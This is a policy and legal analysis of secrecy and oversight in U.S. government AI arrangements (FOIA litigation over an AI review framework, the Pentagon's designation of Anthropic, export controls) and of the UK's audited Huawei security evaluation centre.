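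Exemption 3 applies if another statute requires an agency to withhold the information, sets particular criteria for withholding it, or identifies particular types of material to be withheld. A statute passed since late October 2009 must also cite the exemption. The agency must then show that the statute covers the record. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists laws that courts have accepted, but a listed law does not necessarily cover a particular document.

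The government relied on the 2015 information-sharing act, which protects companies that give the government information about cyber threats. The act expressly refers to FOIA and requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures" shared with the federal government under the act. An indicator might describe a newly found flaw, and a defensive measure might be a technique for blocking an attack.

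The best reply is that the framework is neither. Federal officials wrote it, so nobody shared it with the government, and a procedure for reviewing models does not describe a threat. The government might answer that the text includes security measures companies suggested in their July comments on the draft. That could justify removing a few sentences on how officials store a model, but it would not easily justify removing the clauses on who conducts a review or how long it takes.

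The NSA's position in the EPIC case was much stronger, because the 1959 act protects anything about the agency's activities, whoever wrote it. In the case the Justice Department summarised, Exemptions 1 and 3 both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. The framework case requires two separate inquiries, so a judge could find that officials had properly classified the document and still reject the claim under the 2015 act.

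### Exemption 5: can a finished framework be a deliberation?

Exemption 5 covers memorandums and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. The government claimed three of the exemption's privileges: deliberative process, presidential communications and attorney-client.

The deliberative process privilege protects advice and drafts so that officials can speak frankly before they decide. To qualify, a document must predate the decision and be part of the discussion that led to it. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for access to government records, complains that agencies use the privilege as a catch-all for withholding embarrassing documents, and points out that they can waive it.

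In 1975 the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* that the privilege does not protect the opinions and interpretations that an agency actually applies. Lawyers call this the rule against secret law. In a 2021 case about draft opinions on endangered species, the court said the test is whether the agency treats a document as its settled position. A draft loses the privilege if officials adopt it as policy, but not if they abandon it and nothing follows.

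Most of the evidence suggests that the framework is a settled policy. A White House official told Axios that it "was complete by the deadline", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same. According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes the executive order of 24 May as a draft but does not describe the framework as one. In September, officials were still telling companies which partners could have early access, which suggests that a procedure was in use.

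Some evidence supports treating the framework as deliberative. Forlini (2026) reported that the companies reviewed a "current draft" on 4 August, and The Daily Signal reported that the document's "evolving nature" was one of the reasons for secrecy. But agencies often revise their rules, and a rule that officials already apply is not deliberative just because it might change. The government could also argue that a voluntary text is not "law", but the case law extends to the policies that officials follow in practice, and the framework apparently tells them how to conduct a review.

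The companies' involvement also makes it harder for the government to withhold the documents under Exemption 5, which covers communications inside the government. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption to papers that Native American tribes had exchanged with the Interior Department about water rights, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI developers that comment on the rules for reviewing their own products are in a similar position. An agency also generally gives up the deliberative privilege for a document it shows to outsiders.

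The presidential communications privilege could be more useful to the government because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. It protects communications with the president and with White House advisers who are preparing advice for him. Whether it applies depends on who sent or received a document and why. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who has filed a separate FOIA request for the framework, was therefore too sweeping when he told The Daily Signal that the cyber director's office and the implementing agencies "do not have executive privilege". But the order told agencies to write the framework, and the framework was meant to organise their dealings with companies, not to advise the president.

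Judges have disagreed about how far the privilege extends to finished policies. In 2013 Ellen Huvelle, a federal trial judge in Washington, ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. She reasoned that the president had distributed it across the government as an instruction, and that withholding it would amount to governing by secret law. The same year another judge on that court rejected EPIC's request for a 2008 presidential directive on cybersecurity, finding that the NSA's copy was not an agency record. The government released most of that directive in 2014, while EPIC's appeal was pending.

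The administration has also invoked the presidential privilege to withhold a memo by former Attorney General Pam Bondi on whether the president could accept a jet from Qatar. The Justice Department cited the privilege in a letter of 6 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026). A White House official called this standard procedure for memos that advise the president. Whether or not that refusal was justified, a legal memo for the president is much closer to the purpose of the privilege than a procedure that officials have shown to several companies.

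Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice, so it is a stronger reason to withhold the draft executive order than the framework. The government is likely to keep the draft order secret because it was written before a decision was made and reportedly includes discussion with the Justice Department's legal advisers. Protect Democracy might therefore obtain the framework without learning what legal authority officials thought they had.

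### Exemption 4: the letters about trusted partners

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person. The government applied it to the 28 messages because of the customer lists behind the partners' names, and also claimed Exemptions 1 and 3 for the same messages.

A customer list is probably not a trade secret under D.C. Circuit law, which requires a direct relationship between the information and the process of making a product (FOIA Wiki, *Exemption 4*). The government must therefore rely on the broader category of commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. Companies often keep customer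 lists private, so the government should meet the confidentiality requirement if it can show that it made such a promise.

It is less clear that the government "obtained" the information from anyone. A developer may have supplied a list of customers, but the messages record which of them officials approved, which is the government's own decision. If a developer proposed 50 customers and officials approved 20, the list of 20 came from the government.

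In response, the government can cite a case about the Boeing 737 MAX. After two fatal crashes, a passengers' group asked the Federal Aviation Administration for the documents the agency had relied on in letting the aircraft fly again. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the agency withhold Boeing's submissions and any of the agency's own comments that would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. The name of an approved partner similarly reveals one of the developer's customers, so it will probably stay secret unless the partner has already announced its access.

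Withholding the rest of each message is harder to justify. It may include the date, the number of partners approved, the conditions on their access and perhaps the reasons for choosing them. Officials could delete the names and release these details without identifying a customer, although the claims under Exemptions 1 and 3 might still block some of the details. If the messages are classified, the government would also have to explain how it handled them, because officials may not send classified information to a company over ordinary email.

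The public has an interest in how partners are chosen. Hendrix (2026), editor of the news site Tech Policy Press, told the court in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* that when access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 resumed in June, it was initially limited to about 100 organisations named in an unpublished annex. He wanted to investigate whether officials had favoured insiders or donors, but did not allege that they had. Removing the names would hinder that investigation. Publishing the selection criteria would at least let a rejected organisation check whether it met them.

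### Secret existence and secret content

| | EPIC v. NSA | Protect Democracy v. Office of the National Cyber Director |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government admit that records existed? | No | Yes, 30 of them |
| Did it have to search? | No | It searched and listed what it found |
| Exemptions | 3, under the NSA's 1959 statute | 1, 3, 4 and 5 |
| What the requester could dispute | Whether an answer would reveal an NSA activity | The date, status and treatment of each record |
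| Result | The NSA won on appeal in 2012 | No reported ruling on the exemptions by early December 2026 |

Protect Democracy is in a much better position than EPIC was. It can compare the date of the framework with the official's remark about unclassified documents, and ask why emails to private companies are classified. EPIC could make no such arguments because the NSA never admitted that any document existed. Protect Democracy also obtained its index less than three months after its request, although many FOIA lawsuits take years.

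Much of this advantage comes from the government's own announcements. Executive Order 14409 had publicly called for the framework and a White House official had confirmed that it was finished, so a Glomar response would have been absurd. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *ONCD 2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) lists "Not applicable" for the number of such responses the office gave in the previous fiscal year. The law therefore gives officials an unfortunate incentive to stay silent, because announcing an agreement exposes an agency to a detailed lawsuit, while saying nothing may let it conceal that the agreement exists.

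Protect Democracy did not sue the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered frontier models. If somebody asked the NSA whether it had designated a particular model, the agency could refuse to say, citing the 1959 act and the EPIC ruling, and would probably win in court. The public might then learn how the review works but not which models have gone through it.

If the parties do not settle, the government will have to support its claims with sworn statements, and the judge can read the seven pages in private before deciding. If Protect Democracy wins, the court would most plausibly order the government to release procedural passages but let it redact security details. Such an order would not decide whether the framework is lawful or whether officials have applied it fairly. Those questions would require a different lawsuit, most likely from a company the government had restricted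 or excluded.

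## Pentagon contracts and the orders against Anthropic: what courts can review

In March 2026 Anthropic filed two lawsuits challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The two sides had failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's models. The litigation put emails, negotiating positions and an internal memorandum on the public record, so outsiders now know more about the failed contract than about most of the contracts other AI companies signed. In June one of Anthropic's customers brought a third lawsuit, over export controls. In each case the government had issued an order that a judge could examine, which usually doesn't happen when a company agrees to what officials want.

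### AI on classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and it made similar awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI that summer. Military users already had Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include permission for "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

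OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic on 27 February. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection AI.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contract, which let the Pentagon use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, the company added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It said the contract fixed the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so officials could not loosen the limits by rewriting a policy. Outsiders would need the full text to confirm that. Google did not publish its terms, which, according to press reports, allowed any lawful government purpose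 and gave the company no veto over operations.

The public still does not know which military units use the models, which safeguards the companies removed, how the models performed in testing, or what happens if either side breaks the contract. The court record answers some of these questions about Anthropic. Its policy for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two remaining limits, because it could not change or shut down a model after delivery. It also could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if the military had used Claude for mass surveillance.

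### Who can inspect a secret contract

Some members of Congress can learn about classified Pentagon contracts. The House and Senate armed services committees authorise defence programmes, and the appropriations committees fund them. These committees can examine classified budget documents and question officials in closed session. For a few especially sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can limit reports to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

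The Pentagon's inspector general can audit the contracts. The secretary may stop an audit to protect national security, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. The Government Accountability Office can also review contract records. The Pentagon made the 2025 awards through "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside most procurement rules. The office's powers over these are more limited, but it has a right to examine those worth more than $5 million, with some exceptions.

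These bodies learn a contract's secret terms only by asking, and they usually cannot publish what they find. Asking may also have become harder. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to cooperate with the White House on those requests. A committee can still subpoena a company, but the White House may now learn what the committee wants before the company replies.

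### Secrecy and opaque machines

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House national security lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that military AI worsens an existing accountability problem. National security decisions are already a "black box" to most people because the government classifies them, so the public relies on a few cleared officials, lawyers and legislators to check that the decisions are lawful and competent. AI systems are a second black box because even their users often cannot tell why a system produced a particular answer.

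Secrecy and opacity compound each other in a classified AI system. Independent researchers cannot test it as they could an opaque commercial model. A cleared inspector could ask the author of a secret human decision to explain it, but may find that nobody can explain the system's output. If an analyst approved a strike because a model had identified a building as a command post, a committee could read the whole file without learning what had led the model to that conclusion.

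One objection is that people also explain their decisions poorly, and a model can at least take the same test thousands of times. The court record partly supports this, since the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version of Claude in realistic scenarios before approving it. A committee that cannot follow a model's reasoning could still ask for the model's error rate, but only if it knows the tests exist and has staff who understand them.

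Deeks wants Congress to legislate, but she also looks to less traditional checks, including technology companies and foreign allies. Companies know their models' weaknesses better than legislators do. Anthropic tried to act as such a check when it told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then cited AI's opacity as an argument against the company, warning in a memorandum of a "black box controlled by a hostile party". It later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

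### Why a voluntary agreement rarely reaches a judge

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. Unless another statute provides for review, the plaintiff must challenge a final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A suggestion, a preliminary view or an opening position in a negotiation usually is not final.

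The plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A plaintiff who merely disapproves of a government policy does not have standing.

Executive Order 14409 also makes court challenges harder because, like most executive orders, it says that it creates no enforceable rights (section 5(c) in the Federal Register text). This clause cannot cancel rights that come from the Constitution or a statute, but someone with a complaint about the White House framework must find another law that officials broke.

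A developer in the framework would probably fail the test for final agency action. Suppose the NSA designates its model and officials ask the developer to delay release. The designation may be the agency's final decision, but the developer can lawfully ignore the request. A court might also find that the developer accepted the losses from waiting. The developer would have a better case if officials disclosed its trade secrets, because in 1979 the Supreme Court allowed companies to seek review of such disclosures.

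An excluded rival would find it hard to prove that officials caused its loss of customers, because customers who switch to officially approved models make their own choices. A company that asked to become a trusted partner and was refused could show a more direct injury, but it would have to persuade a judge that the refusal broke a legal standard. The order contains very few such standards, and courts generally do not review a decision if the law gives them no standard to judge it by.

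A member of the public who fears that officials tested a dangerous model carelessly would almost certainly lack standing to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who thought the NSA was probably intercepting their calls lacked standing because the harm they feared was too speculative. The risk from a badly tested model is even more remote for any one person. FOIA is an exception because anyone who is refused a record they requested has suffered an injury that a court can remedy. This helps explain why outsiders have sued to obtain the framework's text rather than to challenge its contents.

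### The Pentagon's orders against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest it was insecure, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work. He also said the Defense Production Act could be used to compel Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

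Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump instructed every federal agency in a post to stop using Anthropic's technology. In a later post, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

Officials wrote the justification afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

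| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also data extraction and other manipulation |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in early December | Permanent injunction against the designation | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

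### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She readily treated Hegseth's social media post banning business with Anthropic as final agency action, because the ban took effect immediately, came from the head of the department and implicitly threatened to stop contracting with anyone who ignored it. By the time the government conceded that no statute authorised the ban, more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns.

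She applied the same test to other agencies and found that the Treasury, the State Department and several others had taken final action by ordering an end to their use of Claude. The Commerce Department, NASA and three more had not, because the record did not show that they had finished deciding. An agency that only suspends a product while it decides what to do may therefore avoid review under the act, even though the company loses the business in the meantime.

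Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the increased risk. It also assumed that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation, a technical mistake the company could have corrected. In the lawsuit, the government abandoned that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version.

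The ruling also enforced a duty to explain the decision to Congress. Before a designation under section 3252, the secretary must tell the relevant committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that discussion. The government argued that its procedural errors were harmless and noted that Congress had not asked for more information. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that Congress's silence did not show what it would have done with a proper explanation. The court examined the letters only because Anthropic had sued. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, there would have been no designation or letters to review.

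The court ordered lasting relief but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objected that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military user faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026).

### The ruling in Washington

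The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to that concern. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition against the reaffirmation, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

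Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation in September. The main question was what it means to "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas read the phrase as covering any control over how the product works, even if the supplier has no bad motive. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it had manipulated the model in this sense. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) pointed out that the same reasoning could apply to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

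The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority cited requests from government users that Claude had refused. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had later resolved those problems. Lin had attributed one of them, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial model.

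The two rulings on the statutes can both be right, because section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not, but their conclusions about free speech conflict. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, noting that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation. Lin had relied on the timing of the orders and the language officials used. The wording of Michael's memorandum makes it hard to believe that the press statements played no part, but Anthropic probably would not have faced a designation if it had accepted the term.

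Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage by hostile actors, not at an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. No decision had been reported by early December. Anthropic's victory in California is of limited practical help for now,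 because the surviving designation still keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the department.

### The June export-control directive

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June was also a direct use of government power, but the law gives courts much less room to review it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic would need permission to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or provide them to foreign nationals anywhere, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers the same day to make sure it complied.

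Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to the models. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion could probably show standing for those employees, since the order covered them expressly. Its claim would be weaker for staff who were American citizens, because Anthropic had cut them off as a precaution.

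Legion asked the court to set the directive aside, the usual remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export-control work from the APA's provisions on judicial review and public comment. The D.C. Circuit applied the exemption in 2022, when a Chinese textile company challenged restrictions on its trade. A plaintiff can still bring constitutional claims, or argue that officials clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The Supreme Court stressed in 2025 that the second argument rarely succeeds.

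Legion's best argument may be that a Canadian engineer who sends Claude a prompt receives an answer, not a copy of the model. The department has traditionally distinguished between using software remotely and exporting it. But to win, Legion would probably have to show that the department plainly exceeded its authority, not just that it misinterpreted the law.

The department withdrew the directive a week after Legion sued. A court normally dismisses a case as moot when no order remains to set aside. Legion could reply that Lutnick had reserved the power to restore the restrictions, and courts do not always dismiss a case just because the defendant has stopped the disputed conduct. No ruling on whether the directive was lawful has been reported.

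Congress has better access to export-control decisions than the courts do. The 2018 act requires the department to give information it has obtained to a committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks. The Senate Banking Committee has jurisdiction, so Elizabeth Warren, its senior minority member, could ask for Anthropic's submissions now.

### When pressure becomes coercion

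The government may try to persuade a company or refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. But the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that the First Amendment bars officials from threatening a company with adverse government action in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The court unanimously allowed the NRA to pursue its claim.

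Courts look at the whole exchange, including the official's power, any mention of consequences and whether the company understood the words as a threat. Hegseth's meeting with Amodei had all of these features. Lin cited *Vullo* for a narrower point, that the government can suppress speech by attacking business relationships. She decided the case mainly on retaliation, which concerns punishment for speech rather than a threat beforehand.

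*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, shows how hard it is to challenge government pressure on someone else. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of them had standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure was unlawful. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts, and the plaintiffs could not connect particular removals to particular demands, despite a record of more than 26,000 pages.

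A customer who could not use GPT-5.6 in June, when OpenAI limited its release at the government's request, would face the same problem, because OpenAI might have restricted the model for its own reasons. The customer would also have to show that the government meant to suppress speech, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of an AI model. A security review that delays every powerful model equally would be harder to challenge than an order that criticises one company's ideology.

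### Are agreements made under threat voluntary?

The government answers that a developer can decline a review and still release its model, because the executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement. It also says a military buyer is entitled to insist on its own terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers and that none would have a veto over the department. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that soldiers would "sleep better" knowing that no private company could insert its opinions into the chain of command.

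The second argument is correct but incomplete. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, and a company that loses a sale because it rejects the buyer's conditions has not been coerced. But the government threatened much more than the loss of a contract when it tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and every company that supplied the military. Lin noted that making a public example of a company deters others, in this case probably other AI companies and defence contractors.

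The June directive raises similar doubts about the framework, since officials lifted the directive after Anthropic had promised to cooperate. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, asked what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI. A developer deciding whether to join the framework that summer had good reason to ask the same about itself, even if nobody in government threatened it.

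No public evidence shows that any company joined the framework because of a threat. Leading developers had worked with the testing center for almost two years before these orders, and they may gain customers from a government review. Anthropic said in June that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the dispute. It may have meant this, or it may have seen little to gain from suing over export controls because its legal case was so weak.

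The D.C. Circuit's decision makes the threat of a designation more credible, because for now the Pentagon can lawfully designate a supplier that acted without malice. If a company privately gives in to such a threat, a court is unlikely to hear of it, but a committee could question the company about it under oath. Knowing what happens to a developer that refuses a review would also help, but no leading developer is publicly known to have refused one.

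## The audited arrangement between Huawei and the British government

Outsiders usually get to examine a voluntary security agreement only after a leak or a dispute, but Britain gradually built regular scrutiny into its agreement with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. From 2010 Huawei ran and paid for a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with security clearances examined its equipment for the British authorities. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre, an accounting firm audited its independence every year, and the government published the board's reports. No statute required Huawei to take part, so the case is a good test of whether audits and public reporting can work when participation is voluntary.

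### How Huawei entered the network

In 2003, BT, which ran much of Britain's telephone network, told officials that Huawei wanted to supply equipment for a £10 billion upgrade. Officials left the choice to BT, which awarded Huawei a contract in December 2005. Officials first told a minister about the security concerns in January 2006, when they needed the home secretary's agreement to help BT monitor Huawei's work.

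This history comes from the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The committee consists of members of both houses of Parliament who can read highly classified material. Officials first told the committee that they had not consulted ministers because the government had no power to block the contract. They later acknowledged that the Telecommunications Act 1984 gave the government that power. They had feared that blocking the contract would damage trade and diplomacy, and that BT would claim hundreds of millions of pounds in compensation. Patricia Hewitt, then the trade secretary, had discussed the contract with BT, but only its effect on competition and British business. Officials did not use the opportunity to raise security with her.

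The committee said it was "shocked". In July 2013 the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee’s Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) conceded that officials should have informed ministers, but said there had been improvements since. The failure also affected Parliament, because for three years no minister could have answered a question about the contract's security. The committee was also slow to inform the public. The Security Service and the signals agency GCHQ had given it evidence about the risk in January 2008, five years before it published its report.

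### What the Banbury centre did

Other British operators began buying from Huawei, and in February 2010 the government proposed an evaluation centre. It opened that November under a written agreement that neither side appears to have published. Staff tested some products in isolation and others as part of an operator's network. They concentrated on updates, where GCHQ thought an attacker would be most likely to hide malicious code. To do this properly, they needed Huawei's source code, the version of a program that people can read. Huawei's headquarters was reluctant to let all of it leave China, and the centre did not receive any code for the underlying software platform until March 2012.

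Huawei employed and paid the centre's staff, who numbered 22 in January 2013 and 39 by the end of 2020. All needed the same level of British security clearance as intelligence officers. The centre's first head, Andy Hopkins, had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Staff reported faults to Huawei's engineers, the British authorities and the network operators, which had to decide how to respond. Operators did not have to use the centre, and in 2013 only three of the five that bought Huawei equipment used it.

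Until it asked, the committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. GCHQ defended the arrangement, arguing that Huawei employees could influence the company's engineers more than outside contractors could, and could see its internal database of faults. The committee replied that better engineering would not protect Britain against a weakness inserted deliberately. It called the arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. If that proved impossible, it wanted GCHQ to audit the centre's work and the government to help select its staff.

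Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, reviewed the centre and chose the weaker option of keeping its staff as Huawei employees. The published summary, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), explained that Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would complicate access for anyone who was not an employee. Darroch recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of the centre's senior managers and that a new board oversee its work.

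### The board and the audit

The board began work in early 2014. Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's head of cyber security, chaired it, and Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei, was deputy chair. The other nine members were the head of Huawei's British business, the head of the Banbury centre, five officials, and one executive each from BT and Vodafone, both Huawei customers. No member came from Parliament, a university or a consumer group. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

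| Check | Who carried it out | What it covered | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination of products | Centre staff, employed by Huawei | Code and equipment used in Britain | General findings and selected examples |
| Technical review | GCHQ, later its National Cyber Security Centre | The skill of the centre's staff and the quality of Huawei's products | A summary |
| Management audit | Ernst & Young, paid by the government | The centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters | A summary |
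| Annual report | The oversight board | All of the above | The report, without some annexes |

Ernst & Young checked whether headquarters could interfere with the centre through its budget, staffing, purchasing, reports or choice of products, or by delaying code and equipment. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* described three weaknesses, including that Huawei's British management had set staff bonuses without consulting the head of the centre, who would review them in future. The auditors found no major concern about independence that year and reached similar conclusions in later audits.

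The board told the auditors not to assess the centre's technical skill or give an opinion on whether the oversight system as a whole was suitable. Under the board's terms of reference, the chair and deputy chair had to agree on the auditor, so a Huawei executive helped choose the firm that would assess Huawei's influence.

The terms of reference did not call for publication either. They required the board to report each year to the national security adviser, who would send a summary to the chair of the parliamentary committee and decide who else could read the report. The government could therefore have stopped publishing at any time, as the American testing center later did with most of its reports on American models.

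### From sufficient to limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's first three reports were reassuring. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the board still told the national security adviser that the risks from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". The first report gave few technical details, and The Register (2015) noted that it did not explain which technologies or threats the centre investigated.

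The conclusion changed in July 2018, when the HCSEC Oversight Board said in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) that it could offer "only limited assurance". The main reason was that staff could not confirm that the code they had examined was the code running in British networks. A well-managed company can turn the same source code into a runnable program twice and get equivalent results, but Huawei generally could not. A reviewer might therefore find nothing wrong in the source code while the equipment ran something different. Many products also relied on another company's software that would lose its normal support in 2020, often years before the products reached the end of their lives.

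The board was harsher in March 2019, when its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and reported no material progress on the earlier problems. Staff had compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one held 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. The newer one had only six copies but still appeared to include code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006. Huawei's programmers had also given unsafe functions the names of safe ones, so someone checking the source code could easily miss the danger. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

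The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. But any capable attacker could use them to disrupt a network or read its traffic, although operators' network designs made an attack harder. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's briefing, called the report the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security that any national government had yet made.

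The board's main conclusions had been slow to reflect the evidence. The centre had described many of the same problems in an internal report in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings. The board discussed the mismatch between source code and products in its 2017 report but still judged the risks sufficiently mitigated, so a reader who relied on the summary would have learned of the problem a year late.

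The seventh report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (June 2021), appears to be the last that the government published. The board credited Huawei with fixing every vulnerability that the centre had reported in 2020. Huawei had also shown that source code matched the finished product for eight software builds. But the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

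### What the public versions left out

The board said that its reports contained its full analysis and needed no confidential annex. But in 2015 it removed two documents from the published terms of reference, citing commercial sensitivity. One set out how Huawei's headquarters would supply information to the centre, and the other was the letter in which headquarters granted the centre its independence. The auditors checked Huawei against the promises in these documents, so readers could learn that the company had mostly kept them but not how demanding they were.

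Later reports included a little more detail. Huawei had 12 weeks to deliver hardware the centre requested, but the centre's staff told the 2018 auditors that this deadline was "aspirational". In 2020 Huawei delivered six of nine hardware requests late. The board decided that the delays had done no harm.

The government also kept the full audits confidential, and the reports did not list most individual vulnerabilities. Withholding the vulnerabilities was sensible, because attackers could have used them before operators fixed them. The case for withholding the audits was weaker, since they dealt with budgets, staffing and delivery dates.

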